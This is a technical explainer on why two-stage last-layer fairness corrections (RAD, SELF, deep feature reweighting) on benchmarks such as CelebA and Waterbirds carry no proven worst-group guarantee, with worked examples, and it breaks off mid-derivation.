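# Why two-stage last-layer fairness corrections carry no guarantee and need an audit

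## What a two-stage last-layer correction does

A two-stage last-layer correction adjusts a trained classifier that makes too many mistakes on some groups. In the first stage, an algorithm estimates which examples belong to those groups. In the second, it refits only the network's final layer, with more weight on those examples. Nobody has to label the training examples by group, and the computation takes minutes, whereas retraining the network might take days. The best-known methods of this kind date from 2023 and 2024.

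### Features and head

A neural network classifier has two parts. The earlier layers turn an input $x$, say a photograph, into a list of numbers, its features, written $\Phi(x)$. For ResNet-50, the image network in most of the experiments below, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer, or head, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and so gives every class a score. The prediction is the class with the highest score:

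$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \; \big( w_y \cdot \Phi(x) + b_y \big)$$

With two classes, the head amounts to one flat boundary in feature space, set by 2,049 numbers. The layers beneath it contain more than twenty million numbers. When a repair changes only the head, the features are "frozen", meaning the same photograph yields the same $\Phi(x)$ before and after.

Developers ordinarily train both parts together by minimising the average loss over the training set, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label:

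$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation trains a model to minimise the average loss over its training examples. Every example has equal weight, so a group that makes up one percent of the data supplies one percent of the losses in that average.

One example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that the training set holds 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. If a model responded to signs of gender and answered "not blond" for every man, its errors on men would make up less than 1% of all the training photographs. Gender here has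 a spurious correlation with the class label, meaning that the link holds in the training data but the prediction should not depend on it.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 on this task with standard training. Its test accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% on the worst group, blond men, or about 74 of 180. Training accuracy did not reveal this problem, because the network had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. When they penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent this near-perfect fit, the problem was visible in training but no smaller, with accuracy on the worst group at 40.4% in training and 37.8% on the test set.

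Four other benchmarks are common in this literature. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and about 95% of the training images have matching backgrounds. CivilComments consists of public comments on news sites, labelled toxic or civil, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. In Coloured MNIST, the task is to classify a handwritten digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9), and 90% of the low digits are green and 90% of the high ones are red. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.

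### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group in these benchmarks is a set of examples that share a class label and an attribute. CelebA has four: blond men, blond women, and men and women who are not blond. Write $A_g(f)$ for the share of group $g$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly, and $\pi_g$ for the group's share of the data. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \pi_g A_g(f), \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g(f)$$

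The table gives invented numbers for a test set of 10,000 photographs with roughly CelebA's proportions.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 4,400 | 4,268 | 97% |
| Men, not blond | 4,100 | 4,059 | 99% |
| Blond women | 1,400 | 1,288 | 92% |
| Blond men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,655 | 96.6% |

Average accuracy is 96.6% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would add half a percentage point to the average, which a developer who watches only the average could easily mistake for noise. As long as the photographs within each group stay of the same kind, worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on the model's accuracy for any other mixture of the same four groups, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged.

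The figure also depends on the choice of groups. One version of CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities, while another merges the identities and has four groups. For the correction method described in the next part, one team reports 70.1% on the first version, and LaBonte and colleagues report 78.8% and 81.8% on the second for two implementations. Training details may explain some of the difference, but the two versions also measure different things.

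In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out three other fairness measures that recur in later work. Let $Y$ be the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $A$ the protected attribute, each with values 0 and 1.

- Demographic parity: both values of the attribute have the same rate of positive predictions, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$.
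- Equal opportunity: the rates agree among the true positives, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$.
- Equalized odds: the rates agree among the true positives and also among the true negatives.

In the invented table, the classifier violates equal opportunity by 52 percentage points, the gap in true positive rate between blond women and blond men. Demographic parity is an odd fit for this task. In the table, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so even a perfect classifier would violate it. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity in general.

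If worst-group accuracy is at least 90%, women and men can differ by at most 10 points on either of the rates that equalized odds compares. But satisfying the fairness criteria does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A classifier that labels every photograph "not blond" satisfies all three criteria exactly, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Deep feature reweighting

Last-layer retraining became popular through a method that does need group labels, presented in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and found 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey-background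 birds. The features evidently carried most of the information needed to tell the birds apart, and Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the last layer put too much weight on the background.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, goes as follows.

1. Train the network on the full training set in the ordinary way, with no group labels.
2. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so the balanced set has 728 photographs.
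3. Run these photographs through the network once and store their features.
4. Throw away the old head and fit a new one to the stored features by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

With 728 photographs and 2,048 features, a linear model could fit the balanced set in many ways, good and bad. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The strength of that penalty is the only setting to tune. The method needs little computation because the network, which takes the most computation to run, processes each photograph once and never changes. Once the features were stored, fitting a head on 1.2 million images took minutes on one graphics processor. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the leading alternative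 at the time, trains the whole network to minimise the loss of its worst group. It needs group labels for all the training data and has to be retrained for each setting the developer wants to try.

On CelebA, the new head raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Blond men, the worst group, make up under 1% of the data, so their improvement can have added only a fraction of a point to the average, and the other three groups together must have lowered it by a little over four points.

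The word "sufficient" in the paper's title refers to benchmark performance. Kirichenko and colleagues say that ordinary features are "sufficient to achieve state-of-the-art performance on popular spurious correlation benchmarks". This claim is about measured scores on particular datasets and does not guarantee similar results on a new one.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches on the skin appeared only beside benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the group on which the original model was least accurate, so they report that worst-group accuracy improved to 85.8%. By the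 definition given above, it is 77.7% after the correction, because a different group has become the worst. That is still a gain of 13 points over the original model, but less than the 21 points reported.

More recently, in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) described last-layer approaches as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient. They also noted that most of these approaches rely on knowing the spurious attribute and having labels for it.

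### Upweighting and downsampling

Step 2 of deep feature reweighting is an instance of group downsampling. Suppose there are $k$ groups, group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, and the smallest has $n_{\min}$. Downsampling draws a random subset $S_g$ of size $n_{\min}$ from each group and minimises

$$\frac{1}{k\, n_{\min}} \sum_{g} \sum_{i \in S_g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Group upweighting keeps all the data and multiplies the loss of each example in group $g$ by $n/(k\,n_g)$. The group's size then cancels, and what remains is the plain average of the group averages:

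$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{g} \sum_{i \in g} \frac{n}{k\, n_g}\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;=\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

On CelebA's validation set of 19,867 photographs, each photograph of a blond man gets a weight of about 27, and each photograph of a non-blond woman gets about 0.6. Downsampling would instead discard 96% of the photographs.

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved that with unlimited data, downsampling and upweighting have the same objective, and hence the same best head, for any data distribution and loss. With limited data they can produce different heads, because downsampling depends on which examples the draw keeps. In their ten runs on CelebA, downsampling gave an average worst-group error of 19.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.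 Upweighting gave 21.7% every time, and an unweighted head gave 56.7%.

Both objectives average over groups, while the reported score is the minimum over groups. A head can have a low average loss across four groups and still do badly on one of them. Balancing has raised the minimum a lot on these benchmarks, but neither objective guarantees this.

Most of the benefit seems to come from balancing the retraining data. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted a CelebA head on held-out data without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 41.9%. It was 73.7% with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, and 87.0% with all four groups equal in size. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of small to large groups and found that a new head beat ordinary training only when its retraining set was better balanced than the original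 training set.

### Correcting without group labels

Balancing groups requires knowing who is in them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call deep feature reweighting fast and easy to implement, but add that the group labels it needs are rarely available in practice. Often nobody knows in advance which groups matter, or recording group membership would cost too much or intrude on people's privacy.

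Two-stage corrections replace the missing labels with a guess. The definition comes from Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, which the NeurIPS conference published under the title *Enhancing Robustness of Last Layer Two-Stage Fair Model Corrections*. In the first stage a model $f_{\text{bias}}$ that leans on the spurious attribute classifies the retraining set $D$, and the algorithm collects its mistakes in an error set:

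$$E = \{(x, y) \in D : f_{\text{bias}}(x) \neq y\}$$

If $f_{\text{bias}}$ goes largely by gender, it will call most blond men "not blond" and get the men who really are not blond right. The blond men then land in $E$ and most other men stay out of it. The second stage refits the head with more weight on $E$. One version minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus E} \ell\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell\big(f(x), y\big)$$

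with $\lambda$ greater than one. Compared with group upweighting, two weights have taken the place of four, and $\lambda$ no longer follows from the group sizes, which are unknown. The developer has to choose it. In the published experiments the researchers chose such settings with a small validation set that did have group labels, so "without group labels" describes the training data and not the whole procedure.

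The formula with $\lambda$ comes from RAD (regularized annotation of domains), which the same research group had introduced in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). RAD's biased model is a heavily penalised linear head. SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), by LaBonte and colleagues, selects examples that the base model gets wrong, or on which two versions of the model disagree, and adjusts the existing head on those examples alone. Just Train Twice, an older related method, follows the same two stages but retrains the entire network in the second.

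With correct class labels, the guess can work nearly as well as the real group labels. In the NeurIPS paper's comparison on CelebA, RAD reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% and SELF 83.5%, against 86.7% for group upweighting with true group labels. On Waterbirds, SELF scored slightly higher than upweighting, 92.8% to 91.6%. On CivilComments, RAD scored 81.0%, about level with upweighting at 80.3%, but SELF scored 60.6%. Stromberg and colleagues attribute SELF's result to the heavy imbalance between civil and toxic comments.

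"Two-stage" also has a looser meaning, in which training the network is the first stage and refitting the head is the second. Le and colleagues use it this way for deep feature reweighting, and Hill and colleagues for last-layer retraining in general. From here on, the term has its narrower meaning, in which the base model already exists, the first stage infers which examples it serves badly, and the second refits the head. Deep feature reweighting is not a two-stage correction in this sense because it infers nothing about groups.

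Stromberg and colleagues end the discussion of limitations in their NeurIPS paper with a warning about the methods they have just improved. In the general setting, they write, "no two-stage last layer correction can provide guarantees" that the corrected model is fair, and practitioners might assume it is fair without auditing it. They state the lack of guarantees as a remark, without proof. This leaves open whether the claim is true and, if so, how much of the missing guarantee an audit can make up for.

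## What a fairness guarantee would have to promise, and what has been proved

A guarantee is a proved statement about a method, and it holds before anyone has measured how the method does on the problem at hand. Write $P$ for the distribution that the data come from, $S$ for a random retraining set of $n$ examples from $P$, and $f_S$ for the corrected model that the method produces from $S$. Let $A_g(f_S)$ be that model's accuracy on group $g$ over the whole distribution, not just over a sample. A guarantee that worst-group accuracy reaches a level $\tau$ then has the form

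$$\Pr_S\Big[\min_g A_g(f_S) \ge \tau\Big] \ge 1-\delta \qquad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ and every } n \ge n_0$$

Anyone offering a guarantee must specify the bounded quantity (here worst-group accuracy), the class $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions covered, the probability of failure $\delta$, how many examples the method needs ($n_0$), and which labels they must carry. The probability of failure is rarely zero, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. An audit can also yield a bound, but only for one finished model on one distribution.

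### Every distribution, or only some

The most ambitious choice for $\mathcal{P}$ is all distributions, but then no method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in every group. Suppose that the hair-colour labels of men were coin flips with no connection to the photographs. A model would then answer "blond" equally often for men with either label, so its accuracies on the two groups of men would add up to 100%, and the lower could not exceed 50%. This limit applies to a network trained from scratch as well as to a new last layer. A guarantee at $\tau = 50\%$ is possible for all distributions when there are two classes, but it is worthless because random guessing already achieves it.

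A more useful promise compares the corrected model with the best one available:

$$\min_g A_g(f_S) \;\ge\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \, \min_g A_g(h) \;-\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models in the comparison and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only heads on the frozen features, the guarantee is that the method picks nearly the best head. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all classifiers, the shortfall also includes any loss caused by information missing from the features, so a correction can meet the first guarantee but fail the second.

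With group labels, the narrower promise is possible in principle for every distribution. By a standard result of learning theory, the head with the highest worst-group accuracy on the sample is also close to the best head on the distribution, provided that every group has enough examples. For a head with $m$ adjustable numbers and a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, each group needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A ResNet-50 head has 2,049 such numbers, so a shortfall of five percentage points requires about 800,000 examples from the smallest group, ignoring constant factors. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. Finding that head exactly is also computationally hard, and neither upweighting nor downsampling attempts it. A developer without group labels cannot compute worst-group accuracy on the sample, so a two-stage correction cannot use this method.

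### Why a small gap between groups is not enough

Many fairness criteria limit only the difference between groups, so a classifier that always answers "not blond" can satisfy them. Hardt and colleagues therefore look for the predictor with the lowest loss among those that meet equalized odds.

Adding a floor for average accuracy does not solve the problem. In the invented test set of 10,000 photographs above, 8,500 people are not blond. A model that always answers "not blond" is therefore 85% accurate on average, but wrong about every blond person. A guarantee has to bound worst-group accuracy directly to exclude such a model.

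Such a bound also limits the gap, but only to $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 70\%$, it allows a gap of 30 points, which is too large for many applications. A guarantee for those applications would need a separate bound on the gap.

### The status of the 2024 warning

Stromberg and colleagues state in their NeurIPS checklist that their paper presents no theoretical results. Their published abstract reports state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy in experiments where wrong class labels are equally likely in every class. The warning is thus the informed opinion of people who build these methods, not an impossibility theorem.

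The claim could also mean either that nobody has yet proved a guarantee for a two-stage last-layer correction in the general setting or, more strongly, that nobody could. The phrase "can provide" suggests the stronger reading, which needs an argument.

A few months later, Sankar (2025), who co-wrote the paper, offered theoretical guarantees for several prominent last-layer methods in a talk, *Understanding Last Layer Retraining Methods for Fair Classification*. The talk's abstract adds that naive versions of these methods fail when class or group labels are wrong. These guarantees are compatible with the paper's warning if they cover a restricted class of distributions and the warning concerns the general setting. The warning does not apply to methods that adjust the network's internal representations. *FairNet* (2025) presents one such method, with theoretical guarantees and an option to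 work without group labels.

### What is provable when the groups are known

The strongest positive result for last-layer methods comes from Welfert and colleagues. It goes beyond their equivalence between upweighting and downsampling, which does not establish any level of accuracy, because two methods that share a best head can be equally fair or equally unfair.

To obtain a level, Welfert and colleagues model the features. They suppose that the features of each group follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a separate mean for each group and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. Let $\Delta_{\text{class}}$ be the shift in the mean from one class to the other when the attribute stays the same, and $\Delta_{\text{attr}}$ the shift from one attribute value to the other when the class stays the same. Under the assumptions in the table below, the best balanced head has

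$$\min_g A_g = F\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\Delta_{\text{class}}^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \Delta_{\text{class}}}$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The quantity $s$ is the distance between the two classes in units of the spread within a group. At $s = 2$ worst-group accuracy is 84%, and at $s = 4$ it is 98%. The attribute has dropped out of the formula altogether.

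No classifier that uses these features can do better than the balanced head. The examples with any one value of the attribute form two normal clouds at distance $s$. Even the ideal rule for telling two equally common clouds apart has an average error of $1 - F(s/2)$. The larger of the two errors is at least the average, so it cannot be below $1 - F(s/2)$, which is the error of the balanced head.

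Their simulated example has two features, and each of the two minority groups makes up 1/64 of the data. Inserting its parameters into the formulas gives a worst-group accuracy of 99.7% for the balanced head and 81.4% for the unweighted one. The unweighted head relies partly on the attribute, which raises its accuracy on the majority groups and lowers it on the minority groups.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it might fail |
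|---|---|---|
| Normal groups | Each group's features follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance | ResNet-50 features are never negative, so the model is at best an approximation |
| Equal shares | The classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups | Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond |
| Parallel shifts | Changing the class moves the mean equally for both values of the attribute | Blond hair might change the features of men and women differently |
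| Orthogonal shifts | $\Delta_{\text{attr}}^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_{\text{class}} = 0$ | The features that indicate gender might also help to indicate hair colour |
| Known groups | Every retraining example has a correct class label and a correct attribute label | Two-stage corrections exist because attribute labels are missing |
| Unlimited data, squared loss | The head minimises the expected squared error exactly | Developers have limited samples and usually fit heads by logistic regression |

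Equal group shares matter for the comparison with unweighted training, but the balanced head does not depend on them, since balancing removes the group sizes from its objective. However, the balanced head can miss the best worst-group accuracy when the class shift and the attribute shift are not orthogonal. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with unit variance, and the two shifts each have length 2 and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The formula that Welfert and colleagues derive for the best balanced head then gives a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, while a head that ignores the attribute direction would reach 80.7%. Balancing misses the best available head by five points even though the groups are normally distributed, the group labels are correct and the data are unlimited. This happens because balancing minimises an average over the groups, and the head that does so also maximises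 worst-group accuracy only in special cases.

On real data, Welfert and colleagues compared the methods using logistic regression with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty. Upweighting reduced worst-group error from 9.1% to 5.4% on Coloured MNIST and from 14.5% to 10.0% on Waterbirds. Downsampling reduced it to 7.0% and 9.9%, respectively. They suggest that their analysis may hold beyond normal distributions. The ranking of the methods fits the theory on these two datasets and on CelebA, but the experiments did not test whether the theory correctly predicts the accuracy itself, and a correct ranking is much weaker evidence than that would be.

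Their result for limited data is that, with $p$ features, the squared distance between the head's fitted weights and the ideal ones shrinks in proportion to $p/n$ for upweighting and $p/n_{\min}$ for downsampling, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. On CelebA's validation set, these ratios are about 0.1 and 11. However, when the smallest group is a fixed share of the data, the two rates differ only by a constant factor, and the theorem leaves constants unspecified. In the simulation, both methods converged at similar rates. Without the constants, the theorem can't be used to calculate $n_0$ for a given $\tau$ and $\delta$, so it does not complete the guarantee. The best loss weights also change when data is limited, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) explain in *Thumb on the Scale*. In practice, a developer may not need exact balance. *Guiding Data Allocation for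 Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that deep feature reweighting and SELF kept their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA with an unequal mix of groups.

### When a two-stage correction would inherit the result

The theorem uses the group labels to set the weights, and a two-stage correction has only its error set $E$ and the single weight $\lambda$. There is one case in which these suffice. Suppose that the shares of the groups are as in the table, with each minority group making up a share $\pi_0$ of the data and each majority group $\tfrac12 - \pi_0$. Suppose also that the biased model is wrong on every minority example and right on every majority example. Then the choice

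$$\lambda = \frac{\tfrac12 - \pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

gives all four groups the same total weight, and the second stage becomes identical to group upweighting. In the simulated example, $\lambda$ would be 31. For Coloured MNIST, where about 5% of the images fall in each minority group, it would be 9. Under the remaining assumptions, the corrected model would then have the worst-group accuracy $F(s/2)$, and that would be a real guarantee for a two-stage correction.

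The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Normal distributions overlap, so no linear head can perfectly separate minority from majority examples, and the error set can only be approximately right even within the theorem's model. The developer also needs to know $\pi_0$ to set $\lambda$. On CelebA, the four groups all differ in size, so no single weight on blond men could balance the other three groups with one another.

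Hill and colleagues conclude from their experiments that deep feature reweighting, which balances the data using known groups, likely sets an upper limit on the worst-group accuracy of any last-layer method that lacks group labels. The limit is not strict in every experiment, since SELF slightly outperforms group upweighting on Waterbirds. An upper limit indicates how good a two-stage correction might be, but a guarantee would have to rule out bad results.

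### Equalized odds by post-processing

A guarantee that covers every distribution does exist for a different kind of correction. Hardt and colleagues leave the whole classifier alone, including its head, and adjust its answers afterwards. Their rule looks only at the classifier's answer $\hat{Y}$ and the person's protected attribute $A$, and then gives a final answer $\tilde{Y}$, if necessary by a weighted coin flip. With two classes and two attribute values, four probabilities describe such a rule completely:

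$$\Pr(\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = \hat{y},\, A = a), \qquad \hat{y}, a \in \{0, 1\}$$

For each value of the attribute, the classifier's false positive rate and true positive rate are the coordinates of a point. By changing the four probabilities, a developer can move that point anywhere within a parallelogram whose corners are the original point, the point for reversing every answer, and the two points for always answering 0 and always answering 1. Equalized odds requires both attribute values to end at the same point, so that point must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. They always overlap, because both contain the points for the constant answers. Choosing the point with the lowest expected loss is a linear program with four variables, and Hardt and colleagues prove that its solution is the best rule of this form that satisfies equalized odds.

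The proof assumes that the developer knows the joint distribution of $\hat{Y}$, $A$ and the true class $Y$, but nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the classifier. Hardt and colleagues set aside errors in estimating this distribution because, they argue, samples determine it very accurately when the groups are reasonably balanced. The groups in CelebA are not balanced, and with 182 blond men, an estimated true positive rate of 40% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. A rule that equalizes the estimated rates could therefore leave a real gap of several points.

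The invented test set above shows the harm the method can do. The classifier recognises 92% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men, and it wrongly labels 3% of the other women and 1% of the other men "blond". If all errors count equally, the optimal rule changes a "blond" answer to "not blond" with probability 56% for women, and a "not blond" answer to "blond" with probability 0.3% for men.

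| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond women | 92% | 40.2% |
| Accuracy on blond men | 40% | 40.2% |
| Accuracy on women who are not blond | 97% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy on men who are not blond | 99% | 98.7% |
| Average accuracy | 96.6% | 89.9% |

Equalized odds now holds exactly, but blond men are hardly better off, because the rule closes the gap by misclassifying most of the blond women the classifier got right. No other rule of this form could do much for the men, since the classifier's yes-or-no answer carries too little information about them. Even a rule chosen purely to maximise worst-group accuracy could not raise it above 62%. Hardt and colleagues also consider classifiers that output a score, for which a separate threshold for each attribute value can preserve more information.

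They see an advantage in this loss of accuracy. If a lender's model is poor at recognising reliable borrowers in one group, equalized odds prevents the lender from profiting from its greater accuracy on the other group, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data. That argument is plausible where wrong answers hurt the decision maker and the decision maker can improve the model. In the hair colour example, however, the extra errors fall almost entirely on blond women.

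Post-processing also needs every person's protected attribute at decision time, so it does not work when group labels are missing. Its guarantee is universal because it covers only equality between groups, not how accurate the predictions are for each group.

### What would refute a guarantee

A universal guarantee covers every distribution, so a single distribution on which the corrected model remains unfair refutes it, even if the correction gives good results on five benchmarks. The failure may arise at any stage, because each stage depends on the output of the previous one. To refute the guarantee for all two-stage corrections, a counterexample has to be based on something they share: the frozen features, the missing group labels, or the reliance on class labels that may be wrong.

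A guarantee for a restricted class $\mathcal{P}$ holds despite counterexamples outside that class, but the developer has to find out whether the application belongs to it. For the result of Welfert and colleagues, the developer would have to estimate each group's mean and covariance and check how the shifts relate to one another. This would require the group labels that a two-stage correction is supposed to make unnecessary.

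## What a new last layer cannot recover from frozen features

Every two-stage last-layer correction predicts only from the frozen features $\Phi(x)$. If two photographs have the same features, every head gives them the same scores, regardless of the weights used in fitting it. A correction therefore cannot restore a distinction that the earlier layers have erased, even with perfect group labels and unlimited data.

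### Two groups with the same features

Suppose that 40% of the blond men and 40% of the non-blond men share the same feature vector $v$, perhaps because the network discards hair colour in dimly lit photographs of men. A head must give all of these men the same label, so it misclassifies 40% of one group or the other. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, even if the head classifies everyone else correctly.

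In general, let a share $q$ of a group in the positive class and a share $r$ of a group in the negative class have the feature vector $v$. Then for every head

$$\min_g A_g \;\le\; 1 - \min(q, r)$$

A rule that may toss a weighted coin can do somewhat better. If it answers "positive" at $v$ with probability $p$, it errs on a share $q(1-p)$ of one group and $rp$ of the other. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p = q/(q+r)$, so that

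$$\min_g A_g \;\le\; 1 - \frac{qr}{q+r}$$

When both shares are 0.4, the limit is 80%. Last-layer corrections usually produce a fixed rule, so the 60% limit applies to them in this example.

When the overlap is spread over many feature vectors, a fixed rule can assign "blond" to some and "not blond" to others, much as the coin does. But if $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the densities of the features in two groups of opposite classes, the two error rates still add up to at least $\int \min(f_+, f_-)$, so the worse group has an error rate of at least half that. An overlap of 0.4 again caps worst-group accuracy at 80%.

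The original photographs may show everyone's hair colour clearly enough for another network to reach 100% in every group. In that case, the example disproves any guarantee that, for all base models and distributions, a last-layer correction comes close to the best classifier. It does not disprove the narrower guarantee that the correction comes close to the best head on the frozen features, since 60% may be the best that any head can do.

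In practice, two examples rarely have exactly the same 2,048 feature values. Neural collapse can push features together late in training, when the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Hill and colleagues looked for it on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, and it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. Partial overlap is a more realistic concern, and its extent depends on the network and the task.

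### Information that a linear head cannot use

A head can also fail when the features determine the class completely. Let the features be two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each either $1$ or $-1$. The number $u$ records the attribute, and an example is positive when $u = v$. Each of the four combinations is then one group. A linear head computes the score $s(u,v) = w_1 u + w_2 v + b$, and for any choice of weights

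$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) \;=\; 2b \;=\; s(1,-1) + s(-1,1)$$

The head can classify all four groups correctly only if the sum on the left is positive and the sum on the right is negative. Since the sums are equal, it gets at least one whole group wrong, and worst-group accuracy is zero. If the product $uv$ were a third feature, a linear head could reach 100% accuracy.

A poor result from one head is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly notes that when masking a trained network's inputs fails to restore good predictions, a different readout might still recover the target information. A more flexible head may be enough if the features contain the information, but if they don't, the network itself has to change.

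### How well ordinary training learns the core features

Core features are the properties of an input that should determine its class, such as the shape of the bird. These are properties of the photograph, not entries of $\Phi(x)$. The optimistic view of last-layer retraining is that ordinary training captures these properties well and merely weights them badly.

The best evidence for this view comes from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four image and two text datasets, with and without methods for protecting small groups. They then refitted each network's last layer with deep feature reweighting, which they had also introduced. Any difference that remained between the networks had to come mainly from the features.

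On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before the new head was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. With new heads, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. The specialised methods did not keep an advantage of more than one or two percentage points on any dataset. Group DRO had apparently gained most of its advantage by learning a better last layer, which a balanced refit could supply afterwards.

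This comparison is between training methods, and two networks can be equally good while missing the same information. One of the datasets contains satellite images in 62 land-use categories, grouped by world region. The best refitted model was 50.6% accurate in its worst region, which beat the previous best of 47.6% but which few people would call adequate. The experiment does not separate errors caused by the features from those caused by the difficulty of the task or the change in date between training and test images.

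Pretraining also explains part of the success. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, a general image collection, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new last layer. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. When they started from random weights, the refitted models were not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images.

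Across many architectures, base models with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, but not on chest X-rays. Average accuracy can therefore help a developer choose between base models, but it does not show that any of them has adequate features.

### When core features are noisier than spurious ones

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, identified a condition under which ordinary training learns the core features badly. Their model is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let $c$ be the core feature, $s$ the spurious one and $y$ the label, here a number:

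$$y = c + \epsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad s = \begin{cases} y + \epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in training} \\ \epsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in the test} \end{cases}$$

The two noise terms are independent and have standard deviations $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$. During training, both $c$ and $s$ are noisy indicators of $y$, and the prediction with the lowest squared error mixes them:

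$$\alpha c + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

The noisier the core feature, the smaller its share $\alpha$. Suppose that the network has learned just this mixture as its only feature. In the test, $s$ is pure noise, so the feature equals $\alpha c + (1-\alpha)\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$. A new head can multiply it by $1/\alpha$ to restore $c$ to full strength, but this also magnifies the noise. The expected squared error becomes

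$$\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2 \eta_{\text{spu}}^2 \;=\; \eta_{\text{core}}^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right)$$

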